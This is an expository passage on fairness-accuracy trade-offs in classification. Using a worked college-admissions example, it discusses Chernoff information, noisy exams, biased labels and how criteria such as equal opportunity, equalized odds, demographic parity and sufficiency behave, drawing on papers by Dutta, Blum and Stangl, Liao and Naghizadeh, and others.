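Which row is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Lowering group B's cut-off reduces the share of its graduates who are rejected from 7.9% to 2.3%, but it also admits one in five of its non-graduates. That might be acceptable if a year at college is worth having without a degree, but it is harder to defend if those students leave with debts.

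Equalized odds reduces accuracy more. Group B can't reach 2.3% on both kinds of error, so the most accurate solution has rates of 7.9% for both kinds in both groups. The college could achieve this by reversing about 6% of its decisions in group A at random, which helps nobody in group B. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, prove a similar result for a different measure of unfairness, the gap between the groups' overall error rates. They study the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of outcomes for which no algorithm could simultaneously reduce both groups' error rates and the gap between them. If the algorithm can use group membership, the worse-off group has its lowest possible error rate everywhere on the frontier, so the only way to narrow the gap is to raise the other group's error rate.

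The theory of Dutta and colleagues relies on group-specific rules, which the law may not allow. If the college in the example has to use one cut-off for everyone, graduates from the two groups have equal chances of admission only if the cut-off is 4, the mean score of graduates in both groups, or if the college admits everyone or no one. A cut-off of 4 rejects half of all graduates and gives an error of about 25% in each group. Liang and colleagues call inputs *group-skewed* if, as here, one group has the lower error even under the algorithm that is best for the other. They suggest that this may happen when features mean the same thing in both groups but are more accurate for one. With group-skewed inputs, part of the frontier consists of algorithms that narrow the gap in error between the groups by making predictions worse for both.

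### Exponents are not error rates

Theorem 1 compares exponents, which can be equal even when the error rates differ. Suppose 95% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates in group A pass a pass-or-fail exam, compared with 80% and 5% in group B. Swapping graduates with non-graduates and passing with failing turns one group's figures into the other's, so the two groups have the same Chernoff information. The best rule in each group is to admit everyone who passes, which gives a true positive rate of 95% in group A and 80% in group B.

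The opposite can happen too. If 90% of graduates pass in both groups, but 10% of non-graduates pass in group A and 30% in group B, the classes are less separable in group B. Admitting everyone who passes is still the best rule for each group, and it satisfies equal opportunity exactly.

The theorem therefore has exceptions if equal opportunity has its usual meaning of equal true positive rates. It holds for normal distributions in which a group's graduates and non-graduates have the same variance, because each exponent then determines the matching error rate. This section's noisy exam and the paper's own example both meet this condition.

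### A shift in one class

Dutta and colleagues illustrate their theory with noise-free exam scores. In group A, non-graduates again average 0 and graduates average 4, and both distributions have a variance of 1. Group B differs only in that its non-graduates average 1. Chernoff information is 2 in group A and 9/8 in group B.

The best cut-off for group B is 2.5, halfway between its means. The paper gives 1.5, but this is a mistake, since its other calculations fit only 2.5. With cut-offs of 2 for group A and 2.5 for group B, the college rejects 2.3% of group A's graduates and 6.7% of group B's.

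The violation has a different cause here than in the noisy exam. Graduates in both groups have the same distribution of scores, so any common cut-off would satisfy equal opportunity. The most accurate rules violate it because they set a higher cut-off for group B, where a score of 2.2 more often belongs to a non-graduate. A common cut-off of 2 raises the error in group B from 6.7% to 9.1%, while a common cut-off of 2.5 raises the error in group A from 2.3% to 3.7%.

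The example correctly illustrates the theorem but fits poorly with the paper's explanation. Dutta and colleagues attribute the trade-off to "noisier (and hence biased) mappings for the unprivileged group", but noise that averages zero spreads scores in both directions and can't raise one class's scores by a point. Their model permits the shift only because the observation process may depend on the label. The remedy also differs. If group A's cut-off stays at 2, equal opportunity requires a lower cut-off for group B in the noisy exam and the same cut-off in the paper's example. A college that knew only the two Chernoff information values could not tell which cut-off group B needed.

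### Ideal distributions

If the scores are distorted, accuracy on those scores may be the wrong thing to aim for. Dutta and colleagues propose measuring it on *ideal distributions*, the ones an unbiased observation process might have produced. Their Theorem 2 starts from the fair classifier of Lemma 5, which matches group A's false negative exponent by lowering the cut-off in group B. The theorem guarantees that some pair of distributions P̃₀ and P̃₁ exists for group B with two properties:

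- The fair classifier is the Bayes-optimal classifier for this pair.
- The pair is as separable as group A's scores, so C(P̃₀, P̃₁) = C(Q₀, Q₁).

On such data, the fair classifier is also the most accurate one and the trade-off disappears. The proof constructs the pair by blending the recorded distributions:

P̃₀(x) ∝ P₀(x)^{1−w} P₁(x)^w

P̃₁(x) ∝ P₀(x)^{1−v} P₁(x)^v

Setting v = 1 leaves the graduates' scores unchanged, and a negative w pushes the non-graduates' scores away from them. In the paper's example, w = −1/3 moves the non-graduates' mean from 1 back to 0. The ideal group B then matches group A exactly, and the fair cut-off of 2 is the best one. If the extra point was a measurement error, the method has removed it.

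The noisy exam is a harder test, because there the undistorted data are known. Without the noise, group B's scores would have means of 0 and 4 and a variance of 1. The construction instead gives means of −1.66 and 4 and a variance of 2. It leaves all the noise in place and restores the lost separability by making the non-graduates worse than they are. The fair cut-off of 1.17 performs very differently on the three versions of the data:

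| Scores in group B | Error at the fair cut-off | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 11.3% | 7.9% |
| Ideal distributions from Theorem 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| With the noise removed | 6.2% | 2.3% |

So the fair classifier is optimal for the ideal distributions but not for the construct. If a college obtained a noise-free exam, it should move its cut-off back to 2, which would also satisfy equal opportunity.

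Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that ideal distributions are not unique, and the noisy exam has infinitely many. For any positive s, two normal distributions with means 1.17 − 2s and 1.17 + 2s and variance s² have both properties. None of these pairs is the noise-free one, because their midpoint is 1.17 and its midpoint is 2. Dutta and colleagues suggest choosing the pair closest to the recorded data in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This version of the problem doesn't require equal separability. Among normal distributions with a variance of 2, the closest pair moves both classes down by 0.83 and leaves Chernoff information at 1. Closeness to the distorted data is a reasonable criterion for choosing a substitute dataset, but it doesn't help to find the undistorted one.

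A fair rule has ideal distributions, under which it would be the most accurate, but this is also a weak reason to prefer it because unfair rules have them too. For example, a cut-off of 4 in group B rejects half of its graduates, but it would be the most accurate rule if non-graduates had a mean of 1.17 and graduates a mean of 6.83, each with a variance of 2. Those distributions are as separable as group A's. Preferring the fair rule requires some reason to think that its ideal distributions resemble the true ones.

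Theorem 2 shows only that a fair classifier can lose accuracy on the recorded data and still be accurate on better data. From this, Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy on biased data is a problematic measure of performance. The argument is stronger for biased labels than for the noisy features in their model. The labels in that model are correct, so the 11.3% error in group B consists of real mistakes about applicants, which the college will keep making as long as it uses the recorded scores.

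### Class shares and limited data

The theory assumes that graduates make up half of each group. Suppose that half of group A would graduate but only a fifth of group B, as in the records of the 200 former students. In both groups, scores on a noise-free exam have a mean of 0 for non-graduates and 4 for graduates, with a variance of 1, which gives a Chernoff information of 2. A borderline score in group B more often belongs to a non-graduate, so the best cut-off there rises from 2 to 2.35. The college then rejects 4.9% of group B's graduates and 2.3% of group A's, although the exam separates the classes equally well in both groups.

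An appendix to the paper covers this case. The best threshold becomes log(π₀/π₁), where π₀ and π₁ are the shares of non-graduates and graduates, and the exponents change by an amount that depends on those shares. Dutta and colleagues defend the simpler version because it corresponds to *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on graduates and the accuracy on non-graduates. A college that cares about balanced accuracy would keep the cut-off at 2 in both groups, while one that wants to make as few mistakes as possible would move it in at least one group. For the second college, equal separability does not guarantee equal opportunity.

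The other large simplifying assumption is that data are unlimited. A real college has to estimate the four distributions from past students, and it may have few from group B. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyse how closely a designer with limited data can approach each point on the frontier. They find that the shortage affects the groups unequally, and work out how best to divide a fixed number of samples between the groups. Chernoff information does not account for these effects, because it describes the errors that remain when the college knows the distributions exactly.

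### Unequal separability has more than one cause

Dutta and colleagues define an observation process as unbiased if C(P₀, P₁) equals C(Q₀, Q₁), and as biased otherwise. The definition uses only recorded scores and labels, so it can be checked. It also counts any difference in separability as biased measurement, whatever caused the difference.

Their example has at least two explanations. The exam may give group B's weaker students a point they have not earned. Or the exam may be exact, and group B's non-graduates may know more than group A's because many of them drop out for lack of money. Both explanations produce the same four distributions, but a better exam would help only in the first case. The noisy exam is just as ambiguous, since greater variation in ability within group B could also give its scores a variance of 2.

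The definition can also miss bad measurement. If an exam takes one point off every score in group B, Chernoff information stays the same and the process counts as unbiased, even though some of group B's graduates lose a place under a common cut-off because of the missing point. Chernoff information could also be equal across groups when one group's scores are noisier, if that group's true abilities are easier to separate.

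Dutta and colleagues connect unequal separability to measurement by assuming that the best classifiers in construct space already satisfy equal opportunity. To interpret the ideal distributions as representing the construct, they also explicitly assume that group A's scores are as informative as the construct itself. The first assumption resembles "we're all equal", but it concerns how separable the classes are rather than how able the groups are on average. Anyone who accepts it can attribute the whole gap in separability to measurement; otherwise, the gap shows only that the features predict the label better in one group.

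Cooper and Abrams (2021) complain in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* that work that relies on the "noisier mappings" explanation rarely, if ever, supports it with data. (They credit the phrase to Friedler and colleagues, but it comes from Dutta and colleagues.) The complaint is fair, and the definition is part of the reason such support is rare. As with label bias, supporting the explanation would take a second, better measurement of the same people.

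### Estimating separability from data

An analyst can at least try to measure the size of the gap. Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, call it the *Chernoff Difference*:

CD = |C(P₀, P₁) − C(Q₀, Q₁)|

It is 1 for the noisy exam and 7/8 for Dutta and colleagues' example. With real data nobody knows the four distributions, so Nichani and colleagues built an estimator that works from samples. It uses the fact that Chernoff information depends on the distributions only through their ratio:

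C(P₀, P₁) = −min over 0 < u < 1 of log E[(P₁(x)/P₀(x))^u], averaging over x drawn from P₀

A ratio of two densities is easier to estimate than the densities themselves, so a neural network learns the ratio. The program then averages powers of that ratio over the sample, and a numerical search finds the best u.

Nichani and colleagues compared the estimator with an existing algorithm designed for normal data, using normal distributions with 10,000 samples per class. The two methods gave almost identical results for data with up to 20 dimensions. Small errors appeared between 20 and 30 dimensions, and above 30 the estimates were clearly too high. An analyst with more than 30 features has to compress them first, as Nichani and colleagues did with images of handwritten digits, and compression can remove information about the label.

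They also applied it to Adult, a widely used census dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. With six numerical features, including age, years of education and weekly working hours, the Chernoff Difference between men and women was small. Narrowing the gap in false negative rates reduced accuracy only slightly, as the theory predicts. The second dataset was the High School Longitudinal Study, a survey of American pupils, where the task was to predict which pupils scored in the top half on a mathematics test from family income and four scales of attitudes to mathematics and school. The Chernoff Difference was larger here because the features separated the classes unequally well for white and Asian pupils and for pupils from under-represented minorities, and making the classifier fairer reduced accuracy more.

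These results support the link between unequal separability and the accuracy lost in making a classifier fair, but they do not show that measurement caused either gap. Attitudes and income may predict test scores differently in the two groups of pupils even if the survey recorded all of them perfectly. The small gap on Adult applies only to the six features used, and the basic Chernoff Difference ignores how common high incomes are among men and among women.

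Nichani and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy. Organisations sometimes add random noise to everyone's data so that outsiders can't learn about individuals, and they worked out how equal noise changes the gap in separability between groups. For normal distributions, the gap can grow or shrink. In one of their examples, the class means are 16.5 apart with a standard deviation of 2.43 in one group, and 3.3 apart with a standard deviation of 0.55 in the other. The Chernoff Difference starts at 1.3. Adding noise with a variance of 1.1 to both groups triples it to 3.9, because the group whose class means are closer together loses far more separability.

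In another example, Chernoff information is 0.42 in one group and 11.5 in the other. Adding noise with a variance of about 2 lowers both to 0.34. The gap closes because the noise removes almost everything that made the second group easy to classify. Nichani and colleagues describe cases like this as fairness for free, since some of their noisy classifiers are fairer than clean ones with the same accuracy. But their comparison adjusts the decision rule for only one group. An analyst who has the clean data could always add the noise before classifying, so the clean data must allow every combination of accuracy and fairness that the noisy data allow.

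### Discrimination in the data and in the model

Chernoff information gives a rough limit for each group separately. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) estimates a limit on accuracy for the whole population. It defines *aleatoric discrimination* as discrimination inherent in the data distribution, and *epistemic discrimination* as discrimination that comes from choices made in developing the model. The two are separated by the *fairness Pareto frontier*, the highest accuracy any classifier can reach while keeping unfairness below a chosen level. For the noisy exam, with two groups of equal size, this limit is 94.9% with no fairness constraint and 92.1% under exact equalized odds. If a college's classifier satisfied equalized odds with 88% accuracy, the shortfall of about four points would come from how the model was developed.

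Wang and colleagues find the frontier by searching through tables of outcomes, since searching through every possible classifier would be infeasible. Each table lists how often people with each label in each group receive each prediction, so with two groups and two labels it has only eight numbers. No classifier can produce most of these tables, because the features don't contain enough information. They identify the achievable tables with a theorem from the 1950s by the statistician David Blackwell, which establishes when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision.

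The theorem yields infinitely many constraints, so the algorithm adds them one at a time. It finds the most accurate table that satisfies the constraints so far, looks for the constraint that table violates most, adds it and repeats. The result is an upper bound on the frontier. Any actual classifier gives a lower bound, and the closer the two bounds are, the more precisely they locate the frontier. Without Blackwell's constraints, the estimated limit was close to 100% accuracy at every level of fairness.

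Wang and colleagues compared five existing fairness methods with this bound on Adult and on COMPAS data about defendants. The best methods came very close to the bound, and the researchers reported similar findings for German credit records and the High School Longitudinal Study. A better algorithm could therefore improve little on the best existing methods on these datasets, and Wang and colleagues see diminishing returns in testing new ones there.

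They then erased feature values in Adult, each with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70% for women and 10% for men. They did the same in COMPAS for African-American and white defendants, respectively, and filled every gap with the feature's most common value. As more values went missing for one group, the frontier fell, and so did the accuracy of a leading fairness method at a given level of fairness. The method could still reduce the disparity between groups, but only by giving up much more overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is still considerable room for improvement in handling such data.

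This is the closest of these experiments to unequal measurement, because the damage is known and falls mainly on one group. But to imitate unlimited data, Wang and colleagues trained the classifiers on each whole dataset and drew the test cases from the same data, so the near-perfect results don't carry over to a college with a few hundred past students. The researchers also measured accuracy against the recorded labels, which in COMPAS means recorded reoffending.

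The split between the two kinds of discrimination also depends on which version of the data the analyst uses to calculate the frontier. Wang and colleagues calculated it after filling in the missing values, so their aleatoric discrimination includes any information that the filling destroyed. A woman whose working hours were erased looks the same in the filled data as one who really works the most common number of hours. A model given a record of which values were missing could treat the two differently and might do better than the calculated limit. Discrimination that is "inherent in the data" can also be reduced by improving the data, since restoring the erased values would raise the frontier again.

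## What fairness constraints do when the labels are biased

In the examples so far, the exams were noisy but the labels were correct. Now suppose the exam is sound, but the six-year rule in the college's file makes some labels wrong. Of 100 former students in group B, 50 earned the degree, but 15 of those 50 (30%) had jobs and took seven years. The file therefore lists 35 graduates and 65 failures, though 15 of those 65 (about 23%) graduated. The file is correct for everyone in group A.

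Late finishers are recorded as failures but have the exam scores of graduates, which makes the recorded failures harder to distinguish from the recorded graduates. If scores average 0 for people who never finish and 4 for people who do, with a variance of 1, Chernoff information is 2 with the true labels and about 0.7 with the recorded ones. This loss is larger than the one caused by the noisy exam in the previous section, and it makes label bias another possible cause of unequal separability.

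A model might admit 80% of true graduates and 10% of everyone else. If the late finishers are a random sample of group B's graduates, so are the 35 graduates recorded correctly, so the model would admit 80% of them and the measured true positive rate would be correct. But of the 65 people recorded as failures, the model would admit 5 of the 50 real failures and 12 of the 15 late finishers, so the measured false positive rate would be 17/65, or 26%, compared with 10% in group A.

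An auditor who trusts the file would conclude that the model is too lenient towards group B. To bring the recorded rate down to 10%, the college could admit at most 6.5 of the 65 recorded failures. Since it cannot distinguish late finishers from other graduates, it would have to reject at least 57% of the group's graduates, even if it admitted no one who really failed.

Biased labels also distort risk scores. Among people in group B with a certain exam score, 50% earn the degree, but the file lists only 35% as graduates. A model trained on the file gives these people a score of 0.35, which is perfectly calibrated to the file but lower than their true chance of 0.5.

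### When equal opportunity finds the best classifier

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) asked whether a fairness constraint could make a model trained on biased data more accurate on the true labels. In their setup, each group has its own best classifier, which classifies a share p of the group as positive. Each person's true label independently differs from this classifier's prediction with probability η, so even the best classifier has an error rate of η. Both p and η are the same in the two groups, so the same share of each group has a positive true label.

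Group B makes up a share r of the population, and only its data are faulty. Each of its positives stays in the dataset with probability β₊, and each of its negatives with probability β₋. Each remaining positive then gets a negative label with probability ν. The learner has unlimited data, may use a different rule for each group, and chooses the rules that make the fewest mistakes on the resulting dataset.

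Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, a quarter of them from group B. The best classifier selects half of each group (the "promising half") and has an unavoidable error rate of 20%. The data include every applicant but wrongly record 40% of group B's graduates as failures.

| | A, promising half | A, other half | B, promising half | B, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graduates | 300 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
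| True non-graduates | 75 | 300 | 25 | 100 |
| Recorded graduates | 300 | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Recorded failures | 75 | 300 | 65 | 110 |

In group B's promising half, recorded failures outnumber recorded graduates by 65 to 60, so a learner without a constraint rejects everyone in group B. This produces 75 mistakes on the recorded labels, compared with 80 for the best classifier. On the true labels, rejecting everyone produces 125 mistakes, compared with 50 for the best classifier.

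Equal opportunity prevents this because a college that rejects all of group B's recorded graduates must also reject all of group A's, which adds 225 mistakes in group A to avoid 5 in group B. The best classifier satisfies the constraint on the file because it selects 80% of the recorded graduates in each group (300 of 375 in group A and 60 of 75 in group B).

Theorem 4.1 states when this works in general. Two inequalities must hold:

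(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The first inequality means that the best classifier makes fewer mistakes against the recorded labels than rejecting everybody would, and the second means that it makes fewer than accepting everybody would. In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.44 and 0.64. Multiplied by the 500 people concerned, they give 220 extra mistakes for rejecting everybody (the 225 minus the 5 above) and 320 for accepting everybody.

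The proof needs to compare the best classifier only with rejecting everyone and accepting everyone. If a pair of rules meets equal opportunity but rejects some people the best classifier would accept and accepts some it would reject, undoing both kinds of departure in the right proportion lowers the recorded error while keeping the true positive rate fixed. This can continue until only one kind of departure is left in each group, and equal opportunity forces it to be the same size in both. The recorded error then changes linearly with the size of the departure, so it is lowest either with no departure, which is the best classifier, or with the largest possible departure, which is rejecting everyone or accepting everyone.

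Blum and Stangl give two cases in which the theorem holds for any amount of bias, provided some positives and negatives remain and not all positives are mislabeled. Either group B is at most a third of the data and the inherent error is below 1/4, or group B is at most a quarter and the error is below 1/3. Both cases follow from the worst case, in which nobody is missing and ν is almost 1. The first inequality then reduces to (1 − r)(1 − 2η) > r, so group B must be less than half of the population for this guarantee.

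Outside these cases, the constraint can fail badly. For example, if the groups are the same size, the inherent error is 20%, and the file mislabels 80% of group B's graduates, then the best equal-opportunity rule on the file rejects everyone in both groups.

### Equalized odds and reweighting

Equalized odds rules out the best classifier here because the recorded false positive rates are wrong. In the example, the best classifier's false positive rate is 20% (75/375) in group A, but in the recorded data it appears to be 37% (65/175) in group B.

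Of the rules that satisfy equalized odds on the recorded labels, the one that is most accurate on those labels leaves group B's classifier as it should be but raises group A's true error from 20% to 29%. It admits 94% of group A's promising half and 23% of the other half, just to match a 37% false positive rate that group B has only on the recorded labels.

If the only fault is that some positives are missing, equalized odds works under the same conditions as equal opportunity. If positives are lost at random, those that remain are a representative sample, and the negatives are unaffected, so both error rates stay correct. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) similarly notes that when a population changes over time, equalized odds is unaffected if only the share of positives in a group changes, while demographic parity can drift.

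Another remedy is to reweight the data so that each recorded positive in group B counts for more. Blum and Stangl choose the weight that gives group B the same share of positives as group A. In the example, this weight is 175/75, or 2.33. The 60 recorded graduates in the promising half then count as 140, more than the 65 failures there. The 15 in the other half count as 35, still fewer than the 110 failures there. Ordinary training on the weighted data finds the best classifier.

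Reweighting works when the only fault is wrong labels or missing positives, but it can fail when mislabelling and missing examples occur together. Suppose group B has 240 people, 60 of them positive, and the best classifier is always right. Two-thirds of the negatives go missing, which leaves 60, and half of the positives are labelled negative. The data now have 30 positives among 120 people, the same one-quarter share as in group A, so reweighting changes nothing. But the people whom the best classifier would accept now include 30 recorded positives and 30 recorded negatives. With slightly more mislabelling, the learner would reject all of group B. Equal opportunity still recovers the best classifier in this case.

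### Demographic parity and wrong labels

Blum and Stangl reject demographic parity as a remedy for every kind of data bias they study. In their counterexample, a perfect classifier selects half of each group, but half of group B's positives are missing from the data. In the recorded data, the classifier therefore selects half of group A but only a third of group B, which violates demographic parity.

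This argument depends on people being missing from the data. When the only fault is wrong labels, everyone is still in the dataset with the same features, so each classifier selects the same share of each group as it would with correct labels. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the best classifier admits 375 of 750 and 125 of 250, half of each group, whichever labels the college uses. Among rules that meet demographic parity, it also makes the fewest recorded mistakes, because the promising half of each group has more recorded graduates than the other half, and rejecting everybody again adds 220 mistakes. So their claim that demographic parity has "similar limitations" under wrong labels is mistaken.

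Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive conditions under which demographic parity does recover the best classifier. If nobody is missing, their conditions reduce to

1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η)

and equal opportunity needs exactly the same. If people are missing, however, their theorem on demographic parity can't be right as stated. Its proof assumes that the bias does not change the share of each group that a classifier selects, which is false when positives and negatives go missing at different rates. Its conditions hold in Blum and Stangl's counterexample, where the best classifier breaks the constraint.

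*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes label bias from selective loss of data. Under its definition of label bias, the distribution of features and group membership is the same in the biased and the fair data, so a model's gap in selection rates is the same in both. When data are lost selectively, even the fair model can show a gap in the recorded data, and forcing that gap to zero makes the model less fair. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) mentions that demographic parity does not depend on the labels, which is an advantage in areas such as employment and credit, where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain.

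Demographic parity recovers the best classifier here because the groups contain equal shares of people whom that classifier should select, a form of the "we're all equal" assumption. It won't necessarily do so in other cases of bad labels.

### What recovery depends on

Blum and Stangl call their model stylized, and the recovery of the best classifier depends on three assumptions:

- **Equal base rates.** Suppose the best classifier selects half of group A but only a fifth of group B, and the inherent error is 20% in both. Its true positive rate is then 80% in group A and 50% in group B, so it breaks equal opportunity even with perfect labels.
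- **Equal inherent error.** If the classifier selects half of each group but the error is 20% in group A and 30% in group B, the true positive rates are 80% and 70%.
- **Flips independent of the features.** Among people in group B who are truly positive, the chance of a wrong label must not depend on anything the model can use. If all 50 wrong labels in the example fell in the promising half, the file would list 50 graduates there and 25 in the other half, and the best classifier's true positive rate would appear to be 67%.

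Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal base rates by pointing to offences that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The assumption of equal inherent error is harder to defend when measurement is a concern, because a group with bad labels may well have noisy features too. In the previous section's example, the noisy exam made the best classifier violate equal opportunity even with correct labels, so imposing that constraint cannot recover the best classifier there, however well it compensates for flipped labels. The late finishers also make independence doubtful, because students who work nights probably differ from others in grades and family income.

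Sharma and Deshpande relax parts of the model. They start from how the bias changes the probability of a positive label. If t is a person's true probability, the recorded probability in group B is

(1 − ν)t / [(1 − c)t + c], where c = β₋/β₊

A higher t gives a higher recorded probability, so the bias doesn't change the ranking within the group. The most accurate equal-opportunity rule on the recorded labels is therefore a cut-off on t in each group, although the cut-offs may no longer be at one half. In Blum and Stangl's model, everyone's t is either η or 1 − η, so all cut-offs between those two values classify people identically. Sharma and Deshpande prove that the inequalities of Theorem 4.1 are necessary and sufficient for recovery.

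They then allow the inherent error to vary from person to person up to a maximum δ, provided that the groups still have equal base rates. The same inequalities, with δ in place of η, guarantee recovery.

For an arbitrary distribution, they consider a classifier that may abstain, with a penalty of δ per person. It abstains on anyone whose t lies between δ and 1 − δ, which creates the gap that Blum and Stangl assumed. If this classifier satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides about, and the inequalities hold, then the equal-opportunity rule learnt from the biased data makes the same decisions for those people. The guarantee does not cover the borderline cases, and a group with noisy features may have many of them.

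A further theorem covers any family of classifiers and any distribution with equal base rates, but it requires the best classifier in the family to satisfy equal opportunity and to be *robust*. A robust classifier remains the best after any distortion of the probabilities up to size ε. If nobody is missing from the data, the robustness condition simplifies to ε ≥ rν. With 30% of positives mislabelled in a group that makes up a quarter of the data, the best classifier would have to withstand distortions of size 0.075. Sharma and Deshpande extend the result well beyond the case where everybody has the same error, but every version still requires that the best classifier already be fair on the true labels and that label flips not depend on the features.

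### Scores without a gap

On most exams many people have borderline scores, so the cut-offs do change who gets in. Suppose scores in both groups average 0 for non-graduates and 2 for graduates, with a variance of 1 around each average. The groups are the same size and half the people in each group graduate, but the file wrongly lists 30% of group B's graduates as failures.

| Rule | Cut-offs, A / B | Graduates rejected, A / B | True error, A / B |
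|---|---|---|---|
| Learnt from true labels | 1 / 1 | 15.9% / 15.9% | 15.9% / 15.9% |
| Learnt from the file, no constraint | 1 / 1.46 | 15.9% / 29.4% | 15.9% / 18.3% |
| Learnt from the file, equal opportunity | 1.18 / 1.18 | 20.6% / 20.6% | 16.2% / 16.2% |

Equal opportunity removes the gap in admission rates between graduates of the two groups and lowers the average error from 17.1% to 16.2%. It does not recover the best rule, because the missing graduates in group B still make admission look less worthwhile than it is, so the college is now too strict with both groups. Demographic parity gives the same result here because the two groups have identical distributions of scores.

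Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove this pattern without assuming equal base rates, for a firm that accepts everyone above a cut-off score and earns a profit or a loss on each person accepted. If qualified people in the disadvantaged group are mislabelled as unqualified at a constant rate, the firm's best cut-offs rise for both groups under demographic parity, equal true positive rates (equal opportunity) and equal false positive rates. Measured on the true labels, the new cut-offs still satisfy demographic parity and equal opportunity, but not equal false positive rates. Profit falls under demographic parity and equal opportunity, and may rise or fall under equal false positive rates.

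They also study the opposite error, in which unqualified people from the advantaged group get a positive label. The recorded negatives in that group are still a representative sample of its unqualified people, but the recorded positives now include some unqualified people too. Demographic parity and equal false positive rates on the recorded data therefore still hold for the true population, but equal opportunity generally does not. The table combines these results with those on missing data and risk scores, and shows which criteria carry over from the recorded data to the true population if each fault occurs at random within its class.

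| Criterion | B's positives labelled negative | A's negatives labelled positive | Some of B's positives missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal opportunity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equal false positive rates | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | No | No | Yes |
| Sufficiency | Generally no | Generally no | Generally no |

A fairness criterion remains valid if the labelling errors do not affect the group it is measured on. Equal opportunity, for example, is measured only on people labelled positive, so it fails once that group includes people who are not really positive. Choosing a criterion therefore requires knowing the direction of the labelling errors, which the dataset does not record.

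Fairness criteria that are still met when the labels are biased can reduce a firm's profit by different amounts. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that when few people in the disadvantaged group are qualified, a small amount of mislabelling moves that group's cut-off further under demographic parity than under equal opportunity. The firm therefore loses more profit under demographic parity.

Tests with artificially flipped labels mostly agree with the theory. Liao and Naghizadeh used FICO credit scores and lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers. As they did, the gap in false positive rates grew from below 0.01 to about 0.04 under a constraint meant to remove it, while demographic parity and equal opportunity were still satisfied under their own constraints. Without any constraint, the lender would have excluded Black borrowers entirely, even at fairly low rates of mislabelling.

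All these constraints are less robust to errors in the features. Liao and Naghizadeh consider errors that make people in the disadvantaged group seem less likely to be qualified at a given score than they are. The rule still satisfies equal opportunity if the errors don't change the scores of qualified people, and it still satisfies equal false positive rates if they don't change the scores of unqualified people. If the data understate everybody's score in the group by a constant amount, the rule violates demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates.

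These results concern a rule learnt from bad measurements and then applied to good ones. A college whose exam scores group B one point too low every year learns and applies its rule on scores with the same fault. If its labels are correct, it can equalize the true positive rates on those scores, and the rates will stay equal as long as the fault stays the same. The rates become unequal when the college repairs the exam but keeps the old cut-offs.

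### Calibration to the wrong labels

Favier and colleagues give the relation between recorded and true probabilities for wrong labels in either direction. Let a be the probability that a positive person in some group gets a negative label, and b the probability that a negative person gets a positive one. If neither depends on the features, then for every person in the group

recorded probability = b + (1 − a − b) × true probability

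This is a straight line, with its own slope and intercept for each group. For group B in the college's file, a is 0.3 and b is 0, so the recorded probability is 0.7 times the true one. As long as a + b is below 1, the line preserves the ranking within the group, so correcting the labels is equivalent to moving the group's cut-off. The college wants to admit people with a true probability above one half, so the cut-off on scores learnt from the file should be 0.5 for group A and 0.35 for group B.

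The straight line also explains what happens to sufficiency, which requires a score to mean the same risk in every group. If the model is calibrated to the file in both groups, the file lists 35% of the people with a score of 0.35 as graduates in each group. The true share is 35% in group A and 50% in group B. At a score of 0.6, the true shares are 60% and 86%.

Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, prove a general version for any number of classes. They define the *sufficiency gap* as the average difference between a group's true outcomes and the whole population's at the same score. Their Theorem 4.1 attributes this gap to two differences between the group and the population, one in recorded outcomes at the same score and the other in rates of mislabelling. Satisfying sufficiency on the recorded labels removes the first difference, but the second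 generally remains.

If the rates of mislabelling are the same in every group, a model that satisfies sufficiency on the recorded labels also satisfies it on the true labels. If the rates differ, there is a gap between groups on the true labels unless the difference happens to have no effect at the scores the model gives. Suppose the file also listed 10% of group B's real failures as graduates. The group's recorded probability of graduating would then be 0.1 plus 0.6 times the true probability, and the two would be equal only at 0.25. A model that gave everybody a score of 0.25 would have no gap, but it would be useless for choosing students.

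The theorem matters even for organisations that impose no fairness constraint. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary training tends to produce sufficiency with respect to the training labels. A hospital that diagnoses heart disease less reliably in women could therefore train a model that passes a calibration check against its own records in both sexes but understates women's risk. A model with correct scores would fail that check. If 30% of women's cases and none of men's went undiagnosed, then among patients with a true risk of 0.5, the records would show disease in 50% of men and 35% of women.

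The proof assumes that mislabelling depends only on the true class and the group, and that the labels carry some information about the truth. If doctors miss mild cases more often than severe ones, one straight line no longer describes the error. Zhang and colleagues also developed a training penalty, CMI-REG, which reduces the gap but requires knowing each group's mislabelling rates.

### What the recorded probabilities can rule out

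The file doesn't include those rates, but the straight line limits them. If the file lists a random 30% of group B's graduates as failures, nobody in the group can have a recorded probability of success above 0.7. If a model instead predicts success with 95% confidence for some members of the group, and the file records 95% of them as successes, then it mislabels at most 5% of the group's graduates, unless the errors depend on the features.

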